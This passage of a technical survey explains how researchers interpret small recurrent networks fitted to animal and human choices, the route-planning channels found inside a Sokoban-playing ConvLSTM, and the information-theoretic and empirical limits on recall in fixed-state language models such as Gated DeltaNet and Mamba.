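At $L = 0$ the network chooses each option equally often, and at $L = -3.6$ it chooses option 1 about 3% of the time. To read the network, we plot the change in $L$ after a trial against $L$ before it, with a separate curve for each combination of choice and reward. If one kind of trial keeps repeating, $L$ settles where the curve for that kind of trial crosses zero with a gentle downward slope.

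A worked example shows how the plot tells two strategies apart. Suppose preferences range from −4 to 4. A model-free learner moves $L$ 30% of the way towards 4 after a reward from option 1, towards −4 after a reward from option 2, and towards 0 after any trial without a reward. A Bayesian learner keeps the probability $p$ that option 1 is the one that pays 70% of the time, and sets $L = 4(2p-1)$. If we ignore the small chance of a swap on any one trial, Bayes' rule gives these changes in $L$:

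| Last trial | Model-free, from L = −3.6 | Model-free, from L = 0 | Bayesian, from L = −3.6 | Bayesian, from L = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1, reward | +2.28 | +1.20 | +0.48 | +1.60 |
| Option 1, no reward | +1.08 | 0 | −0.22 | −1.60 |
| Option 2, no reward | +1.08 | 0 | +0.48 | +1.60 |
| Option 2, reward | −0.12 | −1.20 | −0.22 | −1.60 |

For the Bayesian learner, a failure with option 2 is as informative as a success with option 1, so those two rows are identical. The model-free learner treats the two outcomes differently, and a run of failures leaves it with no preference between the options. When a learner that strongly prefers option 2 gets a surprising reward from option 1, its preference changes a lot if it is model-free but barely changes if it is Bayesian.

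The one-unit network fitted to one of the monkeys had the model-free pattern. Trials without a reward moved it towards indifference, unexpected rewards caused large changes, and a failure with one option did not count as a success with the other. Ji-An and colleagues point out that an ordinary model comparison could have reached the same conclusion. The plot also showed where the monkey departed from the textbook strategy. Its learning rate (the change in $L$ divided by the distance to the settling point) varied with its preference, whereas in the model-free columns above it is always 0.3. When its preference was extreme, the effect of a failure depended on which option it had just chosen. Repeated rewards produced a stronger preference for one option than for the other.

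In the two-stage task, the same kind of plot showed that the networks for several rats and mice moved towards indifference when an option led to its less usual second stage and a reward followed. The classical models instead shift their preference towards one of the options. Animals with a stronger move towards indifference tended to do better at the task (a correlation of 0.62).

### Two units and more

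With two units, the plot becomes a map with one axis per unit and an arrow showing where each kind of trial moves the state. For one monkey, the arrows for unrewarded trials pointed to the diagonal, where the two options have equal value. Ji-An and colleagues wrote this as a rule for the value $Q$ of the option the monkey had just tried:

$$Q_{\text{chosen}} \leftarrow Q_{\text{chosen}} + \alpha_0\,(Q_{\text{other}} - Q_{\text{chosen}})$$

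Under this rule, a failure can raise the value of the chosen option, whereas in standard models it would lower it. For example, if the chosen option has a value of 0.2, the other 0.8, and $\alpha_0$ is 0.25, a failure raises the value of the chosen option to 0.35. The researchers added the rule to a classical reinforcement-learning model. The resulting model consists of a few readable equations, and it predicted the monkey's choices nearly as well as the two-unit network did.

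Nobody can draw such a map for many more dimensions, so for larger networks Ji-An and colleagues fitted a linear equation that predicts the change in each state variable from the current values of all of them, with separate coefficients for each kind of trial. In networks fitted to the human data, they found, for example, that a reward from one option could lower the value of the others. But the networks they analysed had only three or four units, while those that predicted people best had between 5 and 20, so their account of human strategies comes from networks that miss some of the behaviour.

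### A price on every channel of memory

Limiting the number of units leaves the researcher to guess how many are needed, and does nothing to keep the units' roles separate. Miller, Eckstein and colleagues, in *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs* (2023), instead gave every network five state variables and made it costly to use them. Each variable passes through a noisy channel on its way to the next step:

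$$\tilde z_t \sim \mathcal N(m z_t,\ \sigma)$$

The network learns both the multiplier $m$ and the noise variance $\sigma$. A separate small network updates each variable, and its inputs go through noisy channels of their own. Training minimises

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{prediction}} + \beta\sum_{b}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\mathcal N(m_b x_{b,t},\sigma_b)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,1)\bigr)$$

where $b$ runs over all the channels and $x_{b,t}$ is the input to channel $b$ at step $t$. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far a channel's output is from pure noise, and here it equals $\tfrac12(\sigma + m^2x^2 - 1 - \ln\sigma)$. A channel with $m=0$ and $\sigma=1$ costs nothing and transmits nothing, so it is closed. A channel with $m=1$ and $\sigma=0.01$ transmits an input of 1 almost intact, at a cost of about 2.3 per step.

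The penalty weight $\beta$ sets how much that penalty adds to the loss. At $\beta = 0.001$ the channel adds 0.0023 per trial, and at $\beta = 0.03$ it adds 0.069. For comparison, a model that guesses between two options with equal probability has a prediction loss of 0.69 per trial. Training tends to close any channel that reduces the prediction loss by less than the penalty it adds, so it closes more channels as $\beta$ rises.

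Miller and colleagues first tried this on simulated agents whose workings they knew. One agent kept a value for each of two options. Training on its choices left two of the network's five variables open, and each changed only after the agent chose the corresponding option. Another agent tracked the overall rate of reward and used it to adjust a preference. The network recovered both variables and how one depended on the other. The researchers also varied the penalty weight $\beta$ from 0.00001 to 0.1. Strong penalties gave models that were too simple and fitted worse, while weak penalties gave models that fitted well but had unnecessary channels. The right structure appeared at the strongest penalty that still gave a good fit.

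They then fitted the choices of 20 rats in a task where the chance of a reward from each of two options drifted over time. For one rat, the networks looked like this:

| Penalty β | Open state variables | What the variables did |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1 | Mixed reward-seeking with a tendency to repeat choices |
| 0.01 | 2 | Added a slower variable just for repeating choices |
| 0.003 | 3 | Added a very slow variable that changed how the other two were updated |

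Across all the rats, networks with $\beta = 0.003$ predicted about as well as the best human-designed model for this dataset, and those with $\beta = 0.001$ did slightly better, about as well as an ordinary LSTM. The fit was still improving at $\beta = 0.001$, the weakest penalty tried, which makes the rule that worked on simulated agents harder to apply. Choosing the simplest model would give a different account of the same rat than choosing the most accurate one.

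### How far small size leads to understanding

In UC San Diego's *How do we reach decisions*, a news article about the tiny networks, Mattar calls them "small enough to be understood but powerful enough to capture complex behavior". The second half of this claim depends on the task. An animal that makes one binary choice per trial may need little memory, and Ji-An and colleagues themselves say that low dimensions are to be expected in tasks this simple. Miller and colleagues also trained ordinary gated networks of different sizes on their data. The table gives the change in the average probability that a network assigned to the actual choice, in percentage points relative to a two-unit network:

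| Units | Simulated two-value agent | Rats, two drifting options | Rats, counting clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.72 | −2.16 | −0.36 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | +0.002 | +0.34 | +0.08 |
| 8 | +0.002 | +0.46 | +0.10 |
| 14 | +0.001 | +0.50 | +0.13 |

Two units are enough for the simulated agent. For the rats, most of the gain also comes from the second unit, but the networks keep improving with more units, and Miller and colleagues conclude that very small networks do not fully capture the rats' behaviour. This doesn't directly contradict the result of Ji-An and colleagues, who used other tasks. They caution that their method can underestimate the number of dimensions if data are limited or if some variables change very slowly. Because they cut sessions into blocks of about 150 trials, their networks would probably have missed any influence that lasted longer. The method can also overestimate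 the number of dimensions, because a gated network may need several units to represent one strongly nonlinear variable.

The first half of the claim, that small networks can be understood, has exceptions too. Miller and colleagues examined two-unit networks that predicted their simulated agents almost as well as larger ones did. For the agent with two separate values, the units often matched the values. For the agent that tracked reward rate and preference, each unit's update depended on the other unit and on every input, so neither unit corresponded to anything in the agent. Many pairs of numbers can carry the same information, and a readable pair predicts no better than the others. Miller and colleagues note that the architectural changes in the tiny-network work, such as letting each unit set the score of just one option, may reduce this problem.

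The plots of preference changes also work for larger networks. Ji-An and colleagues trained a 48-unit LSTM to earn rewards in the two-stage task. Earlier researchers had interpreted such networks as model-based reinforcement learners, partly because of how often they repeated a choice after each kind of trial. The plot instead looked like Bayesian inference with a single variable, except that the same preference could lead to slightly different changes depending on earlier inputs, which appeared as parallel lines. These lines came from what the network stored beyond its current preference, so its behaviour was nearly one-dimensional although the network was not.

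Even if a readable network fits an animal's choices very well, the brain might produce those choices in another way. Miller and colleagues call this the most important limitation of their method, which they describe as a way to generate hypotheses that other experiments must test. A fitted network predicts the value of each variable on every trial, so neuroscientists can look for matching signals in the brain. It also predicts how choices should change if an experimenter silences one of those signals. Later versions of the disentangled network fit mouse choices and dopamine recordings together, using the same state variables for both. This shows that the variables are compatible with the recordings, but only an intervention could show that the animal uses them.

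Ji-An and colleagues also tested their findings using behaviour alone. They trained a classifier to distinguish choices generated by models with a newly found feature from those generated by models without it, then applied it to the animals' real choices. This test guards against features that exist only in the fitted network, but it cannot separate two mechanisms that produce the same choices.

What a network is trained to match can matter as much as its size, and more detailed behavioural data can narrow the range of possible mechanisms. In *Setting up for failure*, Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025) trained recurrent networks to reproduce the full distribution of errors that humans and animals make in a cognitive task. Experiments rarely yield enough data to do this, so they first fitted a statistical model to the responses and used it to generate more. Networks that matched only a few summary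 statistics, or simply learned to do the task well, did not develop the same mechanisms.

The networks may not stay readable on harder tasks. Miller and colleagues expected their method to struggle with tasks much more complex than choosing between two options, perhaps because it would need too much data. *Disentangling Interpretable Cognitive Variables That Support Human Generalization* extends the disentangled network to people doing a complex task with hidden structure, to find out how they learn the abstract variables that let them generalise.

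## The Sokoban network whose plan was found in its memory

Researchers have found where a Sokoban-playing network stores the route it is about to take. The route is in the network's memory, recorded square by square in the same layout as the board. The network carries thousands of numbers, so researchers can't draw its whole behaviour on a page as they can for a network with one or two units.

The network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player must push every box onto a target. The player can't pull a box, so a box in a corner is stuck, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The levels here have four boxes and four targets on a 10 × 10 grid with walls around the edge.

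Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, introduced the network, the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC). They trained it by model-free reinforcement learning, with rewards for placing boxes and solving levels but no built-in model of the game and no search procedure. Its ConvLSTM layers arrange the hidden state $h$ and cell state $c$ of an LSTM as stacks of grids, called channels, with one number per square of the board. Each layer updates them by

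$$c \leftarrow f\odot c + i\odot j, \qquad h \leftarrow o\odot\tanh(c)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The layer computes $f$, $i$, $j$ and $o$ from the current image of the board, its own previous $h$ and the $h$ of the layer below (the top layer feeds the bottom one). For each square it looks mainly at the 3 × 3 block around that square, and it uses the same weights everywhere on the board.

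The standard version has three layers, each with 32 hidden and 32 cell channels, so it carries 3 × 64 × 10 × 10 = 19,200 numbers from move to move. At 32 bits each, that is 614,400 bits, 600 times the state of the Atari networks that Koul and colleagues turned into tables. Before each move, the network runs through its three layers three times, and each run is called a "tick". The network is therefore recurrent within each move as well as from move to move.

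After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99% of ordinary test levels. A much larger network without recurrence solved 96%, and a recurrent network without the grid layout solved 74%. The DRC also did better on harder levels when it had extra time before its first move. Guez and colleagues took this as a sign of planning, but they studied only the network's behaviour, which a large collection of learned habits might also have produced.

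### Probes that read the plan from single squares

To look for a plan inside the network, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own DRC on the 8 × 8 playable area. They defined two facts about each square: the direction in which the next box to leave it will be pushed, and the direction from which the player will next step onto it. Each fact is either one of the four directions or "never". The correct values can't be known until the level is over, so a probe that gets them right early is reading a prediction.

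The smallest probe used only the 32 cell-state numbers at the square in question. It did far better than the same kind of probe applied to the image of the board, which shows that the network itself had computed the prediction. Giving the probe the surrounding 3 × 3 block hardly helped, so the network stores its prediction for a square at that square.

Bush and colleagues then tested whether the network uses these predictions. They built 25 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and 25 with a short and a long route for one box, then rotated and reflected them to get 200 of each type. Without intervention, the network takes the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route, and its vector for the correct direction to the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control,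 they added random vectors of similar length.

| Layer edited | Player's route, probe vectors | Player's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors used as a control often worked too, and their success varied widely from one set to another. The layer 1 box result is therefore the weakest of the six, while the layer 3 box result is hard to explain unless the network uses the plan.

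These were simple levels made for the purpose. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a similar test with their own DRC on the hard levels of the standard collection. Their box probe had an F1 score (which combines missed and false predictions) of 86.4%, and it predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. They then made the smallest change to the state that would raise the probe's score for a chosen direction to a set level. This redirected the box in 49.3% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without obviously trapping the box. Editing the player's predicted direction was much less effective, with a success rate of 7.1% on average and 20.7% at best.

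The edits sometimes failed. The network often ignored an edit that would have made it push a box into a dead end. When the researchers forced a poor route for a few moves and then stopped, the network usually worked out a better one. They had edited only one square, and the rest of the network's state still held evidence against the change.

### Channels that hold one direction each

A probe combines many channels and can give weight to some that the network doesn't use for planning. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues therefore examined all 96 hidden channels of the 2024 network one by one in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). Many were readable without a probe. A "box right" channel, for example, is active on the squares from which a box will be pushed right. Some channels store their map shifted by a square or two, which the researchers corrected for. The last column of the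 table shows how often editing a group of channels made the network switch to a move the researchers had chosen.

| Group | Channels | What they hold | Success of edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Future pushes in one direction | 86.3% |
| Player movement | 10 | Future steps in one direction | 53.2% |
| Combined path | 29 | Future moves in several directions | not reported |
| Next move, at the player's square | 4 | The next move | 98.9% |
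| Next move, copied to all squares | 4 | The next move | 99.7% |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly targets | not reported |
| No label | 21 | Unknown | not reported |

The two highest scores show little about planning, since those channels hold only the move the network is about to make. The box channels scored slightly higher than the 2024 probe (86.3% against 82.5%, with overlapping margins of error). The gain for the player's movement was much larger (53.2% against 20.7%).

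To find out which channels serve as long-term memory, the researchers erased what a channel had carried over and let the network recompute it from the current board and the other channels. Doing this to the 59 path channels in the first three rows reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. To compare groups of equal size, they also tried 37 of the path channels chosen at random, which reduced it by 41.3%.

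Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. This lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions. The network stores the later push in a long-term channel and moves it to a short-term one after the first box has passed.

### How a path starts, grows and disappears

Because each channel has a meaning, the weights between channels can be read as rules for changing the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues used them in 2025 to work out how the network builds a route:

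1. **Starting.** The weights that process the image activate path channels next to boxes and targets. This creates short pieces of route leading away from each box and into each target.
2. **Extending.** Activity in a "box right" channel spreads one square to the right, which extends a route forward from a box, and one square to the left, which extends a route backward from a target. Weaker weights pass activity from one direction to another and produce turns, so routes tend to go straight until something blocks them.
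3. **Checking.** Walls, boxes and targets add negative values to the path channels, so a route stops where a push would be impossible or has already reached its goal.
4. **Dropping.** The weights that extend a route also spread negative values along it. A route that hits a wall therefore fades from the blocked end back towards the last junction, where another direction can take over.
5. **Choosing.** Short-term channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square, so the strongest one wins.

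Suppose a box is on square 1 of an open row and its target is on square 6. The finished plan has "right" on squares 1 to 5. The input image activates "right" on squares 1 and 5, one round of spreading adds squares 2 and 4, and the next adds square 3, which completes the route. The network then copies the box's route into the player's channels, reads the entry at the player's square and makes that move. The next image removes the completed step from the plan.

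The researchers tested some of these steps by changing the network. On one large level, they made the negative values at a wall positive, and the network drew its route through the wall. They repeated this at moments from 512 levels when part of a route had suddenly faded next to a square with negative values. The change prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses. They tested the choosing step on only one level, specially made with two equally good routes. When they removed the weights between "down" and "right", both routes stayed active.

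In another experiment, the researchers started the network with two partly built routes in its state, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion. The network took the longer route. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one still needed two, it took the shorter one. The network normally finds short routes because they are completed first, and nothing in the path channels seems to measure their length.

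Overlapping groups of researchers have reached different conclusions about whether this counts as search. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and selecting the best. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not do this, because they couldn't find a separate value for each plan. The 2025 paper shows competing routes in the state at once and treats the strength of their activity as a kind of value, so it calls the network a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. But a network that picks whichever route joins up first evaluates outcomes only in a loose sense.

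### Extra time before the first move

If the network builds its plan a few squares at a time, more ticks should give it a better plan. Researchers test this with "thinking steps", in which the network receives the same board again and its chosen moves have no effect. Guez and colleagues found that up to ten such steps improved results on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%, while the recurrent network without a grid did not improve. In the 2024 replication, the network solved 76.6% of medium levels without thinking steps, and six steps added 4.7%.

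Bush and colleagues found that over five thinking steps, or 15 ticks, the routes they decoded with probes came closer to what the network later did. Among versions saved during training, only those with a well-formed plan in their state gained reliably from the extra time. The extra time appears to help mainly by preventing early mistakes. In levels that the 2024 network solved only with six thinking steps, it put its first box on a target about four moves too soon without those steps.

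The network sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that most loops began in the first five moves, when the plan was poor, and that the plan improved faster during loops than at comparable moments elsewhere. Giving the network six thinking steps removed about 75% of the early loops. When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of thinking steps, the network followed the same course for at least the next 30 moves in 60% of levels, so the loops mainly gave the network more time to compute.

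The benefit soon runs out. On medium levels, success fell slightly beyond 16 steps, and one level that the network solved with up to 16 became unsolvable for it with 32. Long winding levels larger than 15 × 15 defeated it however long it waited. (For boards of a new size, the researchers replaced its output layers, which only accept a 10 × 10 grid, with a simpler readout.)

According to the 2025 analysis, the network has this limit because activity fades as a route grows, and training on small boards never required activity to travel far. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update the hidden state by 1.2, the network solved winding levels up to 25 × 25. This result is good evidence for their account, because they used that account to choose which weights to change. Larger multipliers could make the hidden state chaotic, and the network then got stuck on wrong routes.

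### Why this state could be read

The plan takes up only about 300 of the memory's 614,400 bits. With five possible values for each of 64 squares, it needs about 149 bits for the boxes and the same for the player. The difficulty was finding those bits, and the memory's layout helped most because each channel is a picture of the board, so the researchers knew which square to compare with which number. The recurrent network without a grid carried only 1,200 numbers, a sixteenth as many as this one, but nothing in its design links a unit to a place on the board.

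Sokoban also made the plan easier to find, because its rules make clear what a plan has to contain. The researchers could therefore list the possible answers in advance and check them against later moves.

Finding the plan did not depend much on recurrence. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a probe on a network with the same kind of grid layout but no recurrence, and the probe's F1 score for box directions was 84.5%, nearly as high as for the DRC. That network computes its plan afresh at every move and can't improve it with more time. Recurrence makes the explanation of how the plan forms shorter, because the same weights act at every tick and on every square.

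The 2025 study found similar readable channels and extension weights in four more DRCs, so they were not specific to one training run. However, the study identified them with an automatic method that matched the manual labels only moderately well (an F1 score of 73.7%).

### What remains unexplained

Nobody has replaced this network with a simpler program that plays the same way. Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain how it decides when to switch from one box to another, and a map of pushes doesn't show this. Moving the player by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changes the chosen route for no apparent reason. The channel labels are also approximate. A linear formula based on the current board and the future moves predicted the box channels with a correlation of 66.4%. For the combined path channels, the largest labelled group, the correlation was 48.0%,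 not much higher than the 40.2% for unlabelled channels. The researchers note that a formula this simple can't capture partly built or rejected routes, so these figures understate what the channels hold.

The method relies on a map, so it doesn't carry over directly to tasks without one. A language model's state isn't divided into squares, even if the model applies the same layers repeatedly, and a researcher usually has no short list of answers that its plan must contain. Bush and colleagues also applied their probes to a simplified version of Pac-Man, but that game is played on a grid too. They leave open whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in an environment without such structure.

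## Fixed-memory language models and the lookup of earlier text

The Sokoban network's plan takes up about 300 bits, and the rules of the game determine what it has to contain. What a language model has to store depends on what it is asked later. Someone may give it a long contract and then ask for the account number on page 3, or for the whole page word for word. A transformer can look up the words in its key-value cache, but a model with a bounded state can return them only if it stored them before the question arrived.

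### The copying bound

Suppose a model reads $n$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$, then receives a signal to repeat them, and has only its state to work from. There are $V^n$ possible texts, and the model needs a different state for each. Since $b$ bits allow at most $2^b$ states,

$$2^b \ge V^n, \qquad\text{or}\qquad b \ge n\log_2 V$$

A model with a state of 32,768 bytes (262,144 bits) and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (14.97 bits each) can copy at most 17,516 tokens without failures. Accepting a few failures barely raises this limit, because a model with a $b$-bit state can correctly copy at most $2^b$ texts of any given length. Each token past the limit reduces the share of texts that the model can copy by a factor of 32,000.

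The bound applies to arbitrary text, such as account numbers, passwords or a list of unfamiliar names. Ordinary prose needs fewer bits because much of it is predictable, and a model has to store only what it could not have predicted. In *Repeat After Me* (2024), Jelassi and colleagues argued against state space models on these grounds and contrasted them with transformers, which can copy much longer strings.

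Zhou (2026), in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling*, derives a similar limit for associative recall that allows for errors. A state of $b$ bits can carry at most $b$ bits of information about the stored values. By Fano's inequality, which relates how often a guess is right to how much the guesser must know, returning one of $V$ equally likely values with probability $1-\varepsilon$ takes at least $(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 V - 1$ bits. The values are independent, so the requirements add up, and the number of pairs is at most

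$$n \le \frac{b}{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 V - 1}$$

For the state above and an accuracy of 90%, this allows about 21,000 pairs. Zhou presents the result as a conflict between constant work per token, constant memory, and recall that grows with the length of the text. But the proof uses only the limit on memory, so a model with a bounded state can't exceed the bound by computing for longer. Zhou's example of a model that gives up only constant work rereads the whole text for every question, and it keeps that text in storage that Zhou doesn't count as part of the state.

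### How a matrix stores pairs

These bounds apply to any method of storage. Most current language models with a bounded state use matrices, and the way a matrix stores things explains why the models remember much less than their number of bits would allow. In the simplest version, linear attention, each token adds the outer product of a value vector and a key vector to the matrix, and a later token reads it with a query vector:

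$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

If the query equals a stored key $k_i$ of length 1, the result is

$$S k_i = v_i + \sum_{j\ne i} (k_j\cdot k_i)\,v_j$$

The first term is the value we want. The sum is interference from the other pairs, each of which contributes in proportion to how similar its key is to $k_i$. Perpendicular keys don't interfere, but a 64-dimensional space can hold only 64 of them.

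The delta rule, which Gated DeltaNet also uses, reduces this problem by writing only the difference between the new value and what the matrix already returns for the key:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

With $\beta_t = 1$, this removes the old value completely before it writes the new one. As an example, we use two fairly similar keys, $k_1 = (1, 0)$ and $k_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, with single numbers as values. We store 10 under key 1, store 5 under key 2, and then replace the 10 with a 2.

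| After this write | Correct answers (key 1, key 2) | Simple addition | Delta rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key 1 → 10 | 10, none | 10, 6 | 10, 6 |
| Key 2 → 5 | 10, 5 | 13, 11 | 9.4, 5 |
| Key 1 → 2 | 2, 5 | 15, 12.2 | 2, 0.56 |

At the second write, the matrix already returns 6 for key 2, so the delta rule writes −1 where simple addition writes 5. Under the delta rule, the matrix always returns the latest value exactly, while simple addition never removes the 10. But the delta rule doesn't protect other stored values when keys overlap. In the last row, 60% of the large correction to key 1 leaked into key 2 and almost erased its value. With perpendicular keys, the delta rule would have given 2 for key 1 and 5 for key 2.

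The same reasoning explains much of the gap between how many bits a memory holds and how many facts it can return. A 64 × 64 matrix of 32-bit numbers holds 131,072 bits. It can return arbitrary value vectors exactly for at most 64 keys, because any further key is a linear combination of those 64 and its output is already determined. Sixty-four tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 carry 958 bits, less than 1% of what the matrix holds. A model can store somewhat more than 64 pairs because the returned vector only has to be close enough to the right token's, but the pairs interfere more as their number grows.

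### Making room by forgetting

A model that reads a long text has to clear out old pairs. Gated DeltaNet does this by scaling down the whole matrix. Kimi Delta Attention, the version in Kimi-Linear, has a separate factor for each coordinate of the key, so it can keep some parts of the memory while others fade. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Gated DeltaNet-2*, write both as one update, which in the notation above is

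$$S_t = S_{t-1} D_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

where $D_t$ is a diagonal matrix of these factors, and $D_t = I$ gives the plain delta rule.

A fact lasts in memory only if it fades very slowly. If each step keeps a fraction $f$ of the memory, a fraction $f^L$ remains after $L$ steps, so keeping half of a value for 2,048 tokens requires $f$ to be at least 0.99966. In some designs a single gate sets both how much to keep and how much to write, and the two add up to 1, so such a gate could then write new information at no more than 0.034% of full strength. In *Naju*, Lim and Yoon (2026) used separate gates for keeping and writing. They tested how well the model recalled old pairs and replaced outdated ones at 2,048 tokens, four times the training length. It scored 99% on recall and 89% on replacement. Mamba scored 62% and 77%, and xLSTM, which also has separate gates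 but a different kind of state, scored 100% and 73%. Gated linear attention scored 7% and 88%, so it could replace information but had lost nearly everything old.

### Recall in trained models

Researchers have tested recall since the first wave of these designs. In *Zoology* (2023), Arora and colleagues tested models on sequences with several keys to look up and found that attention did better than the recurrent alternatives. Differences on this task predicted much of the difference in how well the models modeled ordinary text. In 2024 Arora and colleagues mapped the trade-off between recall and the speed of generating text. Both studies established that the recurrent models were weaker at recall, but they compared whole architectures, which differ in many ways besides the size of their state.

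Zhou compared recall with state size directly. Each sequence contained key-value pairs, random filler and one of the keys, all from a vocabulary of 32 tokens. Zhou trained a new network for every combination of length and number of pairs. The table gives the largest number of pairs at which a network was right at least 90% of the time.

| Design | State or cache at 64 tokens | Pairs recalled, length 32 | Pairs recalled, length 64 |
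|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 524,288 bits | 10 | 16 |
| Hybrid, half attention | 589,824 bits | 10 | 16 |
| Gated linear attention | 65,536 bits | 9 | 4 |
| Linear attention | 65,536 bits | 3 | 1 |
| Mamba | 65,536 bits | 1 | 1 |
| Mamba, larger state | 262,144 bits | 1 | not given |

Ten and 16 were the largest numbers of pairs Zhou tested that fit into these lengths, so the transformer and the hybrid may be able to recall more. At length 64, Zhou doubled the number of pairs from one test to the next, and gated linear attention passed with four pairs but failed with eight.

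The Mamba rows are only weak evidence that a fourfold larger state makes no difference, because a network that can recall only one pair at either size has probably not learned the task, and all the results come from a single random seed. The drop for gated linear attention is more informative. Its state held nine pairs in the shorter sequences and was the same size in the longer ones, so something other than state size must have limited it there.

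Zhou also reports that every bounded-state network used less than 0.1% of its theoretical capacity, which is 18,724 pairs for 65,536 bits. The test could not have given any other result, because a sequence of 32 tokens has room for only ten pairs, or 0.05% of that capacity. The vocabulary of 32 tokens also limits the number of different keys to 32.

### Thirty-two pairs in 32,768 bytes

Larson (2026), in *Constant-Memory Recall*, tested a state the same size as the one in the copying example. The model has two layers, each with a 64 × 64 matrix that it updates by the delta rule. For each sequence, Larson drew 32 tokens, arranged them in a random ring and gave the model each token's successor. The model then had to choose one token's successor from among the 32, so guessing would score 3.1%. Its accuracy averaged 99.95% over three training runs. Accuracy did not fall when Larson added filler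 to lengthen the text before the question to 1,798 tokens, but the filler contained no new pairs to compete with the old ones.

To reduce interference, Larson gave every token a fixed random vector and mixed it into the token's key, which helps keep the keys of different tokens apart. These vectors take up another 24.5 mebibytes outside the state, but they don't change from one text to the next.

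A causal intervention showed that the first layer's matrix held the pairs. Setting it to zero just before the question reduced accuracy to between 0.02% and 3.4%, while setting the second layer's matrix to zero barely changed accuracy. Linear probes, however, failed to recover the stored values from either matrix. They came close only when Larson applied them to the model's final internal vector, after the model had looked up the answer. Someone relying on the probes alone might have concluded that the matrices didn't contain the pairs.

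A ring of 32 tokens can be written in at most 500 bits, even if it can contain any of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. That is under 0.2% of the state's 262,144 bits. The copying bound for this state is more than 17,000 tokens, but the largest demonstrated success is 32 pairs. The true capacity may be higher, since Larson's attempt with 48 pairs failed after only a quarter of the training.

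Larson also trained a transformer with about as many parameters, and it scored 2.8%, no better than guessing. The transformer never learned the task, so this result isn't evidence against attention. Larson tried eleven configurations, with up to 44.6 million parameters and 60,000 training steps, and none got above 9.4% in any run. In Zhou's experiments a much smaller transformer learned a similar task easily, so the likely cause is something in Larson's training setup. The other baseline, a recurrent network that carries a vector, also stayed near chance, but its state was 64 times smaller and it had no way to store a value under a particular key. The study therefore shows what one matrix memory can do, and Larson doesn't claim that it beats the alternatives.

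### Which parts of a design matter at a fixed state size

Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, kept the state at 1,024 numbers and changed one component at a time. Their one-layer networks had about 29,000 parameters and had to recall the values for up to 32 keys. The component that mattered most was a short convolution, a small filter that mixes each token's features with those of the three tokens before it. It doesn't enlarge the state matrix, but a running model also has to store those three tokens' features. The table shows accuracy with 32 pairs, averaged over 10 to 20 runs.

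| Network | How it clears old information | Without convolution | With convolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | Delta rule and fading | 51.8% | 98.3% |
| RWKV-7 | Removal by key and fading | 65.3% | 99.2% |
| RWKV-7, removal switched off | Fading only | 39.0% | 95.8% |
| Mamba-2 | Fading only | 15.1% | 59.2% |

Guessing one of the values in the sequence would give 6.8%. The convolution probably helps so much because a key and its value are neighbouring tokens. A layer that computes both $k_t$ and $v_t$ from a single token can't easily link a key to its value, but the convolution adds the neighbouring token's features to that token's own.

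Removing old values by key helped a lot without the convolution (26 points in RWKV-7) and only a little with it (3 points). So earlier studies that compared a plain recurrent network with Mamba, which includes a convolution, partly measured the effect of the convolution.

Boesch and Wee checked that the networks were looking up values by shuffling which value went with which key and counting how often a trained network still gave the original value. The rate fell to about chance, so the networks were using the new pairs.

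Training settings also affected the scores. With a higher learning rate, Gated DeltaNet without a convolution rose from 51.8% to 87.0%, while Boesch and Wee's Mamba-2 without one never got above 17.2%. Their version of Mamba-2 also trained less well than the official implementation, which scored 86.7% with the same state size and 95.5% after tuning. With four times the state, the official implementation reached 100%, so a larger state can help a network that has learned the task. The differences between designs also disappeared when they gave every network more memory.

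### Four pairs lost among distractors

The networks that could hold 32 pairs failed at a task with only four, in which Boesch and Wee put the pairs at the start, then distractors in the same format, and the question at the end. They used two-layer networks for this task because no one-layer network could do it, not even one with attention.

| Network | Length 64 | Length 128 | Length 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
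| Attention | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gated DeltaNet with convolution | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Mamba-2 | 1.7% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
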